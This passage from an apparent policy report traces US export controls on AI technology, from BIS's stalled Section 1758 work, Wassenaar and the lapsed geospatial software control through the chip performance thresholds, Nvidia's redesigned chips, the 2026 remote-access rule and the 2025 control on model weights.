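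In November 2021 Tom Cotton and nine other Republican senators wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, asking for faster work. As Torres Trade Law's *BIS's New Approach to Identifying "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2022) describes, they told BIS to follow the example of the intelligence agencies, which had identified five areas of competition with China, including AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. This did little to help BIS with AI, because BIS had already named the field in 2018 and was struggling to choose something specific within it.

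### Proposals to put someone else in charge

Two days after the senators' letter, the commission proposed taking the choice of technologies away from Commerce. According to a summary by Cotoia, a compliance consultant at the Volkov Law Group, Congress would create a Technology Transfer Review Group in the Executive Office of the President, chaired by the Secretary of Defense. Its members would include the White House science director and the secretaries of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, or people they appointed. The group would identify the most sensitive technologies and direct BIS to control them.

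It was the most far-reaching of several attempts to change who decides.

| Proposal | Who would choose the technologies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Senate version of the investment law, June 2018 | CFIUS, for investment reviews only | House negotiators gave the job to Commerce |
| Senator Thom Tillis's bill, 2020 | Treasury and one other CFIUS member, for investment reviews only | Had not become law when Hanke testified in 2021 |
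| House Republican China Task Force, September 2020 | Another bureau or department, if BIS made too little progress | BIS kept the job |
| The commission, November 2021 | A group chaired by Defense | Congress left Section 1758 as it was |

The official text of Section 1758 published in 2024 lists no amendments since 2018, and BIS sent the June 2026 draft rule to the White House. Congress could still have set up such a group under another law, but responsibility for finding the technologies has not changed.

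The proposal would have fixed the weakness in the 2018 design, because a chair with the power to direct BIS could settle disputes between the agencies. Giovanna Cinelli, a fellow at George Mason University's National Security Institute, also told the commission that the Defense Department, the intelligence services and the State Department should take the lead. She recalled that Defense had once kept its own list of militarily critical technologies, until the money ran out.

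Wolf preferred the system of four departments, although it was slow, because no single department had all the expertise. The commission's plan illustrates his concern. The group was to oversee dealings with allies, but Cotoia's list of its members omits the State Department, which has to persuade allies to adopt the same controls. A Defense chair could have ordered BIS to control "machine learning", but BIS staff would still have had to write an entry that an exporter could apply.

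### Telling a stalled process from a careful one

Officials working carefully have some good reasons to keep quiet. Part of their evidence is secret, and Wolf warned that announcing planned controls years in advance might lead companies to move the affected work abroad first. Their silence or refusal to give dates is therefore weak evidence that the work has stalled.

The number of controls can also overstate what the search that Congress ordered produced. BIS could count 37 technologies by 2021 mainly because allied groups had already agreed on most of them and it had only to publish the results. A more useful measure is the number of controls that came out of the search itself. The control on software for DNA synthesis machines did, and an outsider could follow it from the published proposal to the final rule and read BIS's answers to objections.

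Decisions not to act are just as informative. Pelter said a working group might conclude that existing controls were enough for its category. If BIS had announced such a conclusion for speech recognition or machine translation, with reasons, companies would have known not to expect new controls and Congress could have challenged the reasoning. Leaving a category open for years, with neither a proposal nor a refusal, looks much more like stalling.

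An outsider can also check whether the advisory committee meets, whether BIS asks for specialists and gets them, and whether a senior official has said what the controls are for. In the first three years, the committee met three times, BIS asked for five people, and Wolf was still waiting for that statement.

AI fails most of these tests. BIS named eleven AI items in 2018. By the end of 2022, it had neither proposed a Section 1758 entry for any of them nor publicly ruled any out. Its one control on AI software had come through the older, faster procedure, and it did not count its October 2022 controls on AI chips under Section 1758. The working groups may have considered the rest and decided against control, but if so, BIS never told the companies that had written to it about those items.

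## Acting alone or with allies

Even if all four departments had agreed on an AI entry, the United States would still have had to decide whether to impose it alone. BIS can impose a unilateral control on the day it publishes the rule, as it did with the geospatial software in January 2020, but foreign companies can still sell their own versions. A control shared with allies covers more suppliers, but other governments have to accept the wording first.

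Suppose an American company and a French one offer similar image-analysis programs to a mapping agency in Brazil. Under a unilateral US control, the American company has to apply for a licence, while the French company can ship without one. If BIS refuses the licence, the agency buys the French program and the American company loses the sale.

In the Congressional Research Service report *Export Controls—International Coordination*, Casey (2023) adds that partners can help even when no foreign company sells the item, by stopping buyers from passing it on. Casey also notes that a unilateral control may still raise the price by reducing supply. The cost to American industry is uncertain. A 2007 Defense Department study concluded that export controls had encouraged foreign space industries, but some analysts dispute this. An earlier survey of the research found estimates of the losses from all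 export controls ranging from 0.007% to 0.2% of American GDP.

Acting alone can also be a first step toward allied controls. After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls within six months.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement share a control list, but each decides its own export licences. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies worked through a committee called CoCom, which never had more than 17 members. Its members had to approve certain sensitive exports unanimously, so Washington could block an ally's sale to the Soviet Union. They dissolved CoCom in 1994, and Wassenaar began work two years later with Russia as a member. If Wassenaar's members had listed an AI program, France would have been expected to require a licence for a sale to China, but it could still have granted one.

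### Section 1758(c) and the older time limit

Section 1758(c), reproduced on FindLaw, requires the Secretary of State to propose each technology the agencies identify to the relevant international control group, after consulting Commerce, Defense and other agencies. If the group has not added the technology within three years of the proposal, the "applicable agency head" may determine whether national security concerns justify the United States continuing to control it alone. For a dual-use item, that official is presumably the Secretary of Commerce.

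The subsection sets no deadline for State's proposal, so the three years may start late. The agency head "may" make a determination but does not have to. Nothing in the text ends the control if nobody decides, so on the most natural reading it continues.

Congress allowed BIS to control a technology without waiting for State's talks and to persuade allies afterwards. In practice, BIS has mostly sought their agreement first.

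Since 2012, BIS had controlled items in its temporary 0Y521 class before allies agreed to do the same, and Akin Gump described Section 1758 as essentially writing that process into law. When BIS created the class, some companies complained that an item could stay in it for three years. BIS replied in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) that allies needed that long to assess an item and agree on a control. It concluded that three years might occasionally be too short, and let the Under Secretary who heads BIS extend a listing further.

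The two procedures are similar but differ in what happens when officials do nothing. The table compares the statute with the 0Y521 rules in eCFR's *Regional stability*.

| | 0Y521 class | Section 1758(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit starts | When BIS lists the item | When State proposes the item to the allied group |
| Length | One year, with two possible one-year renewals | Three years |
| Condition for renewal | The government has already proposed a shared control | No renewal needed |
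| After three years | The Under Secretary may extend the listing and must publish the decision | The agency head may decide whether to continue alone |
| If nobody acts | The item becomes EAR99 | The law sets no end date |

### How the geospatial control ended

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the geospatial software on 6 January 2020, and the listing was due to end a year later. The bureau said the government planned to propose a shared control to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

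The government proposed the control to Wassenaar within the year, according to BIS's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). But Wassenaar did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, so its members could not consider the proposal. BIS renewed the control on 6 January 2021. A year later, BIS reported that the pandemic had limited Wassenaar's deliberations in 2021 and left too little time to discuss the proposal. BIS renewed the control again, until 6 January 2023, so that the government could pursue the proposal in 2022.

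The pandemic explains the first delay better than the second. Wassenaar members still took up other proposals in 2021, including the four that BIS adopted in August 2022. Perhaps those were more urgent, or members had doubts about the delayed proposal. American lawyers had struggled with words such as "geospatial", and 41 other governments would have had to accept the same wording.

BIS did not extend the control a third time. An extension would have required a notice in the Federal Register and a new date in the table of 0Y521 items. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of that table from June 2026, has an amendment history that ends with the January 2022 renewal. Both this copy and BIS's own give 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99. Listings expire automatically, so the software has been EAR99 since then.

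The wording of the control is still in the table, which could mislead an exporter, because an item's presence there does not show that its control is still in force. For example, the table still contains an epoxy for hiding components from X-ray inspection, although that listing was due to end in November 2016.

The software's maker can now sell it to most countries without a licence, and foreign engineers in the United States can generally work on its source code. The usual EAR99 limits still apply. The lapse presumably affected investment reviews as well, because the investment law counts items on the Commerce Control List as critical technologies if BIS controls them for regional stability, as it did this software.

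Akin Gump had expected the choice between the 0Y521 procedure and Section 1758 to make little difference, but it affected how the control ended. Under the 0Y521 rules, the control ended because nobody acted. Under Section 1758, the three years would have started with the proposal to Wassenaar and run out sometime between January 2023 and January 2024, but the control would probably have stayed in place after that until someone removed it.

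BIS could have kept the control without Wassenaar's agreement if the Under Secretary had found that this served national security or foreign policy. Its reason for letting the control lapse is not public. An oversight seems unlikely, because BIS had renewed the control on time twice. Officials may have decided that it was no longer worth keeping, particularly since programmers abroad could build something similar from free software.

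### The September 2024 rule

By 2024, Russia's membership was a more serious problem for Wassenaar than the pandemic had been. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States and 37 other countries had responded with export controls against it. As a member, Russia could still veto any new item.

*Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late 2024 paper by Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains why the other Wassenaar members could not easily get around Russia. Wassenaar has 42 members, holds one plenary meeting a year, and can take up to three years to add a technology. It has no procedure for expelling a member, and any expulsion would need Russia's own vote. Officials in the United States and Europe discussed proceeding without Russia, but a new organisation would have been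 hard to create, and many countries base their national laws on the existing Wassenaar lists.

Governments began to adopt matching controls separately. France imposed export controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductor items in February 2024, followed by Britain in March and Canada in June. The United States adopted a rule in September covering quantum computers, chipmaking tools and metal 3D printing.

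In *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), BIS acknowledged that the relevant allied group had not adopted the controls and promised to seek its agreement under Section 1758(c). Meanwhile, it imposed the controls under its own authority. The rule created 18 new entries. Most have codes like 3A901, where the 9 after the letter distinguishes them from entries that the formal groups have agreed on.

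The rule also created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, which works as follows:

1. BIS requires a licence to send the item to any country.
2. A partner government, such as Japan's, adopts an equivalent control on the same item.
3. BIS adds that country and item to a table on its website.
4. American companies can then ship the item there without applying for a licence, and companies there can send it on to other countries that qualify for that item.

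Eligibility for the exception depends on the item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not metal 3D printers qualifies only for the computers. CSIS counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced similar controls, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception gives governments a reason to match American controls, though perhaps not a strong one. BIS presumes denial of applications for China, but it already presumes approval for a group of mostly allied countries, so the main benefit for them is less paperwork and waiting.

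BIS also limited the effect on foreign staff, which had been one of industry's main objections to controlling AI. More than half of the quantum-related degrees from American universities go to temporary residents, and BIS wrote that requiring a licence for each affected employee would be "devastating" to progress in the field. It therefore gave companies standing permission to share quantum technology with employees from countries such as China, as long as they report on it every year. The geospatial control had no such provision, and its only licence exception was for the US government.

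*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that Russia's veto blocked several additions to the Wassenaar control list and led a growing number of states to adopt the proposed controls on their own. The European Union did the same that autumn. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites a press report that the European Commission had not acted without international consensus since the invasion of Ukraine. It is hard to tell how much the veto alone drove these moves, since Wassenaar was slow even before the war.

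Russia has blocked some proposals in the Wassenaar Arrangement but let others through, so members have still been able to update their control lists. They did so again at their December 2025 meeting in Vienna, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

### Why AI software did not take the same route

The 2024 framework resembled the small group of allies that James Lewis had proposed for AI years earlier, but it covered no AI software. Neither did any of the other national measures that CSIS listed for 2024. CSIS mentioned an effort to bring "highly advanced artificial intelligence applications" into Wassenaar but did not identify a proposal.

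Timing is part of the explanation. The geospatial control had expired 20 months before BIS created the new licence exception in September 2024, so the United States had no AI software control for its partners to match. But BIS could have revived the old control or replaced it with a better one, and did not. Four months later, it issued its control on trained AI models unilaterally.

The 2024 partners also had specific controls to adopt, which BIS said in its announcement had "reached broad technical agreement" among them. SIPRI's account suggests how governments can reach such agreement despite a veto, since many of the controls that states adopted separately in 2025 had first been discussed at Wassenaar. Even when a proposal is vetoed, experts from many countries have already examined its wording. The geospatial entry is the only proposal for AI software that BIS has described publicly,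 and BIS said that Wassenaar had not discussed it sufficiently by the end of 2021.

Wassenaar members were able to agree on software controls. Casey recounts that France and Britain persuaded them in 2013 to control certain hacking and network surveillance tools. Critics feared that the wording would obstruct legitimate cybersecurity research, and the United States spent 2016 and 2017 negotiating changes. BIS did not publish its own rule until October 2021, eight years after the agreement. A country can correct a bad entry on its own list alone, but all 42 members have to agree to correct one they have adopted together. This was a good reason to be cautious about proposing a vague AI entry.

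Differences over China may also have discouraged governments from adopting a shared AI control. *Kevin Wolf Testimony* notes that governments built the present system in the 1990s mainly to stop the spread of weapons. Wassenaar's founding terms rule out targeting any state or group of states, while Congress was most worried about China. European governments are wary of controls that openly single out China, and some countries' laws allow only controls that rest on an international effort. But a dozen governments acted on quantum computers despite the same difficulties.

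Russia's veto therefore explains why countries adopted the quantum controls outside Wassenaar much better than it explains the lack of AI software controls. From September 2024, the United States and its allies had a way to act without Russia, but there is no public sign that any of them proposed using it to control AI software.

Allies would also have found AI software harder to control together than chipmaking equipment. Programmers almost anywhere can build AI software from free code libraries, so an agreement among a dozen governments would leave out many sellers. Companies in just three countries, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, make much of the world's chipmaking equipment.

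## Controlling chips instead of software

Analysts had noticed this difference between AI software and chipmaking equipment well before the government acted on it. In a 2020 paper for CSET, Flynn advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software and treated the machines that make chips as a better target. The same year, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why hardware matters in another CSET paper, *AI Chips*. Training a large model consists mainly of multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers, and chips designed for this work can be tens to thousands of times more efficient at it than ordinary processors. A developer without them can still train a model, but training takes much longer and uses far more electricity.

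### The case for hardware before 2022

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in the same 2018 defence act that contained ECRA, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) called Commerce's delay in identifying emerging technologies "unacceptable" and asked for first lists by the end of that year. But the commission thought controls on AI algorithms would probably fail, because the algorithms were widely available and already in commercial use. It expected more from controls on equipment that only the United States and a few close allies produced.

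Its main target was photolithography equipment, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. China accounted for 29% of world imports of chipmaking equipment between 2014 and 2018, and none of the largest manufacturers was Chinese. To keep China two generations behind, the commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse by default any application to sell it the machines needed for chips at the 16-nanometre generation and below. This would also make it harder for Chinese factories to repair the machines they already had.

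The commission was much more cautious about the chips themselves. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors would badly damage American industry. For the most powerful AI chips, it proposed only that sellers certify that their customers would not use them for human rights abuses, and that they send BIS a quarterly list of sales to China. It admitted that such end-use controls would not stop a determined adversary.

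### The rule of October 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. A year earlier, Kevin Wolf had told Congress's China commission that officials needed a stated purpose for controls on commercial technology. Sullivan's speech came close to providing one, at least for computing.

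Three weeks later BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an interim final rule with four main parts:

- a licence requirement for sending advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China;
- a licence requirement for a wider range of goods if the seller knows they are for a Chinese supercomputer;
- similar requirements for chipmaking equipment, and for almost any item going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips;
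- restrictions on Americans who help such factories, even if no American goods are involved.

BIS would presume denial for most applications. It expected about 1,700 more applications a year, roughly a twentieth of the number it had reviewed in 2019.

BIS also described the danger, which it had not done for any of the eleven AI items in its 2018 notice. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for jamming and signals intelligence, to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to watch its own citizens. Someone drafting an entry can use that list to decide which chips matter, since a laptop processor, for example, is of little use for simulating a nuclear explosion.

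BIS issued the controls under ECRA, but it relied on Section 1762 rather than Section 1758. Section 1762 exempts export rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before a rule takes effect. For chipmaking equipment, BIS wrote that the need was too urgent for a Section 1758 rule, which would include a notice and comment period. It gave no separate explanation for the chips, which it controlled under the same authority.

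This confirmed Akin Gump's 2018 argument that Commerce could control the same technologies without Section 1758. By avoiding Section 1758, BIS also did not have to weigh the section's three factors or ask the State Department to propose the control abroad. BIS lost little by doing so. It even kept the link to investment reviews, because it controlled the chips for regional stability, as it had the geospatial software.

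### How chips got past each step

| Step | AI software | Advanced chips in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | No obvious quantity to measure | Two figures from the maker's brochure |
| Foreign supply | Free libraries, available everywhere | A few American designers, and foreign factories that rely on American tools |
| Copying | Anyone with the file can copy it | Each buyer needs the physical chip |
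| Publication | Published code is outside the EAR | Publishing a description gives nobody a chip |
| Foreign staff in the United States | Needed a licence to see the geospatial source code | Exempt from the new licence requirement |
| Public comment | Section 1758 requires it | Came after the rule took effect |
| Allies | The government took its one entry to Wassenaar, which never adopted it | The United States acted first and alone |

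The row on foreign supply concerns factories outside the United States, above all in Taiwan, which make most advanced chips. An ordinary licence requirement would not have stopped a Chinese company from ordering a chip there. BIS therefore extended its rules to foreign-made chips that passed the performance threshold if the seller knew they were going to China. The rules applied only if the chip's makers had used certain American software or know-how, or if the factory relied on equipment that came from such know-how. In practice every leading factory relied on such equipment. The French seller of image-analysis software in the earlier example needed nothing American to make its product, so it could ignore American rules.

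Exempting foreign staff removed the objection that Google and the universities had pressed hardest in 2019. But BIS had accidentally undercut the exemption by listing the know-how for computers containing the chips under a second reason for control, which required licences for foreign employees from every country except Canada. After a commenter noticed, BIS corrected the mistake in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also confirmed there that the restrictions on Americans did not cover published information or fundamental research.

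BIS received 43 comments, covering 78 topics, after the controls were in force, and answered them a year later. Several commenters asked it to consult industry before publishing next time. BIS replied that it had spoken to its technical advisory committees, and that even a six-month delay before the rule took effect would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts. Such stockpiling is possible only when the supplier controls the flow of goods, whereas anyone using free software can already make as many copies as they want.

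BIS simplified the rule's threshold in response to comments made after the rule came out, but the haste still caused problems for companies. One commenter thought only a small group of experts could understand the rule, a complaint BIS rejected. Another said that BIS did not seem ready to advise people on the rule when it came out. This suggests that a measurable threshold makes a chip easier to classify but doesn't make the surrounding rules easy to follow.

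BIS promised to replace its unilateral controls if an international group adopted the same ones. It most needed the help of Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies made machines that no American company made. Both countries soon adopted controls on chipmaking equipment.

### The arithmetic of the first threshold

The chip entry, 3A090, originally set two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

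1. It could exchange data with other chips, apart from its working memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting traffic in both directions.
2. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on, came to 4,800 or more.

The first condition matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips spend much of their time passing results to each other. The second condition multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it is working on, so that chips can be compared fairly when their makers quote speeds for different lengths. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, for a product of 4,800 in both cases.

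Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, introduced the A100 in 2020. Its published specifications give 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the calculation is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 barely met both conditions. Nvidia also advertised 624 trillion operations a second for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but BIS told exporters to ignore such figures and use the speed for ordinary data.

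An exporter or customs officer could do this calculation in a minute, whereas no similar calculation was possible for the terms "geospatial" and "rotational pattern".

### Redesigned chips and the answer of October 2023

Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it did not meet the first condition and needed no licence. In 2023 Nvidia sold a similarly slowed version of the H100, the A100's much faster successor, as the H800. Engineers could partly make up for the slower connections by arranging the training so that the chips exchanged less data.

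Nvidia broke no rule by designing the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits, but the chips showed that BIS had chosen one of its two measures badly. A year after its first rule, BIS conceded that some uncontrolled chips had "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

In October 2023 it dropped the connection speed and introduced two new measures:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second × length of the numbers in bits.
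- **Performance density** = TPP ÷ the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with advanced transistors.

TPP is essentially the old calculation with a clearer definition of "operation". Commenters had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for the term. BIS now counted one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations, which left the A100's score at 4,992.

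The entry covers a chip in its strictest group if TPP is at least 4,800, or if TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 5.92. The second test is aimed at buyers who would replace one powerful chip with several small ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664, but the density would still be 6.04, so they would still need a licence. If Nvidia cut it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the entry, but a customer would have to connect four times as many chips.

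BIS also created a lower tier for chips that a well-funded developer could still use for large-scale training. It starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these chips to China if they notified BIS first.

The table applies both versions to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
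|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the second version. Its TPP is 32 points below the threshold in the lower group's first test, and its density is slightly too low to meet the second. Nvidia cut the chip's calculating speed to less than a sixth of the H200's but kept its memory and connections fast. Memory and connection speed matter more for running a finished model for users than for training one, and BIS's tests did not measure either speed.

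The revision also extended the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It covered shipments to several dozen more countries as well, since buyers there might re-export the chips.

### Closing other gaps

BIS kept adding controls as it learned of new ways to evade the old ones. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended them to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. The following month, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed the companies that manufacture and package chips for others. A manufacturer sees a customer's design but may not know whom the customer is acting for. Analysts at CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained, through other companies,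 more than two million AI processor dies (the cut pieces of silicon inside a chip) from Taiwan's leading manufacturer.

Under the 2025 rule, a manufacturer must presume that certain advanced chips belong in the strictest group of 3A090 unless the designer is on an approved list or the manufacturer can show otherwise. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which an exporter classifies its own product and the government has to prove it wrong. The presumption is workable because only a handful of factories can make these chips.

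### Sales to China in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The letter used the H20's own memory bandwidth and connection speed as the threshold, neither of which the published entry mentioned. A letter takes effect faster than a rule, but other companies cannot read it to find out which chips need a licence.

The administration soon reversed the policy, agreeing in July to license the H20 again. In August it announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of the revenue from such sales. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's TPP.

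BIS turned the December decision into a regulation in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Companies still need a licence, but since 15 January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, which is probably why the limit is 21,000.

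The applicant must meet several other conditions:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for the chip because of the Chinese sales.
- Shipments to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples before export.
- The buyer will check its own customers and stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

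Only exports from the United States qualify. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

These conditions mostly protect American buyers from shortages. Apart from the checks on customers and the existing ban on prohibited users, they do little about the military uses that BIS described in 2022. The new ceiling is also more than four times BIS's original TPP threshold. BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and officials argued that Chinese developers who used American chips would remain dependent on them. Because the control rested on a number and a licensing policy, a new administration was able to reverse the policy quickly without changing the definition of an advanced chip.

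### Renting chips in other countries

Until 2026 a Chinese company could avoid most of these controls by renting access to chips abroad. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy the chips legally and let the company log in from Beijing, so the chips never entered China. BIS noted the practice in 2023 and asked cloud companies what rules it should write, but the next attempt to restrict it, in January 2025, was part of the framework that BIS never enforced.

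The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS calls it a logical extension of the existing controls, since a company that may not buy the chips could otherwise use them from a distance. The rule works by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre:

1. A seller needs a licence for any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with their headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
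2. "Large" means a combined TPP above 12 million.
3. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if it played no part in the original export.
4. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

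Twelve million TPP is about 758 H200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. Repeating that in one foreign data centre would bring the centre under the rule. Spreading the work over several linked centres would not avoid this if they share resources and balance work between them. In that case the threshold applies to them together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Renting smaller amounts from unconnected companies would probably still work, but it would be much less useful for training one large model.

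The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was already suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

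This rule was unusual in how it was written as well as in its content. BIS (2026) announced in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule. Treasury is not one of the four departments whose agreement Wolf had described as necessary, and the press release does not mention Defense, State or Energy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Section 1758 left open the question of who decides, but this rule shows that the White House can settle it when it wants to. Exporters must still take their questions to BIS, whose officials are the contacts named in the rule.

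Republicans in Congress welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it closed a gap China had used for years. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster were warier. They called some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable" and advised companies to comment on the 12 million threshold. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

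### What the controls have achieved

The controls should first affect how much computing power each country has. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the technology, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs. American companies have also spent far more on data centres than Chinese companies, so the controls may explain only part of the difference.

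Evidence about Chinese production is more direct. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but he also warned against complacency because China was investing heavily to catch up. Controls on equipment are the most likely reason for such a low figure, since Huawei has plenty of customers and can design competitive chips.

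Smuggling offsets some of the effect. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the smuggling, but even the middle estimate is large compared with Huawei's output.

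Both sides cite DeepSeek. Its V3 model performed about as well as leading American models, and the company put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. Critics concluded that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Defenders reply that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China legally only because of the flaw in the first threshold. They also cite DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem than money, and its researchers, who in late 2025 blamed gaps in a newer model's knowledge on having less computing for training. These statements are persuasive evidence that a shortage of computing limits Chinese developers, but they are less persuasive about how much it matters, because Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average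 of only seven months since 2023.

Whether seven months is worth the drawbacks depends on what a rival could do in that time, and officials have said little about that. If the advantage goes to whoever first has a system that can find weaknesses in other countries' computer networks, a few months could be decisive. A few months would matter much less for weapons that take ten years to develop.

One commenter argued in 2022 that China's military relied mainly on older chips made at home, which the controls would hardly affect. BIS accepted this for some weapons but replied that hypersonic missiles, and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons, needed the best chips. Most of the evidence that would settle the question is secret.

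Another commenter warned that the controls had helped China's own suppliers, and BIS acknowledged that this could happen. Nvidia's experience supports the warning. The company took a $4.5 billion charge in the spring of 2025 because of the H20 restrictions, and in October Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Part of that loss occurred because Beijing told Chinese companies to avoid the H20 even after Washington allowed its sale. However, Chinese chips cannot fully replace the lost American sales as long as Huawei cannot make enough of them.

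A third objection was that China would retaliate. BIS answered in 2023 that such concerns "cannot deter" it from protecting national security. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced new chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. China suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce, but by late 2025 the United States was also suspending export rules of its own in the same negotiations.

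## Controlling the trained model: the rule of January 2025 and its repeal

The chip controls made it harder for a rival to train a powerful model, but they did not stop it from obtaining a model that an American company had already trained. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the first control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

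BIS chose to control the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's design, or rivals can work it out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks.

Unlike in the 2018 list of AI items, BIS named the harms it feared in the rule, such as a model that guides non-experts through making a chemical or biological weapon. The rule also came after BIS had spent about a year working on the policy with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, which the 2018 list had not.

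### What the entry covered

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular job, counted toward the total, but collecting the data did not.

Nvidia's H200 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 20,000 of them running at full speed would reach the threshold in about 58 days. Real training runs use only part of that capacity, so they would take longer.

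BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained on about that many operations, to make dangerous activities much easier.

The entry left out three kinds of model:

- **Published models.** These were exempt however much computing went into them. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold, and judged that for now the benefits of open models outweighed the risks.
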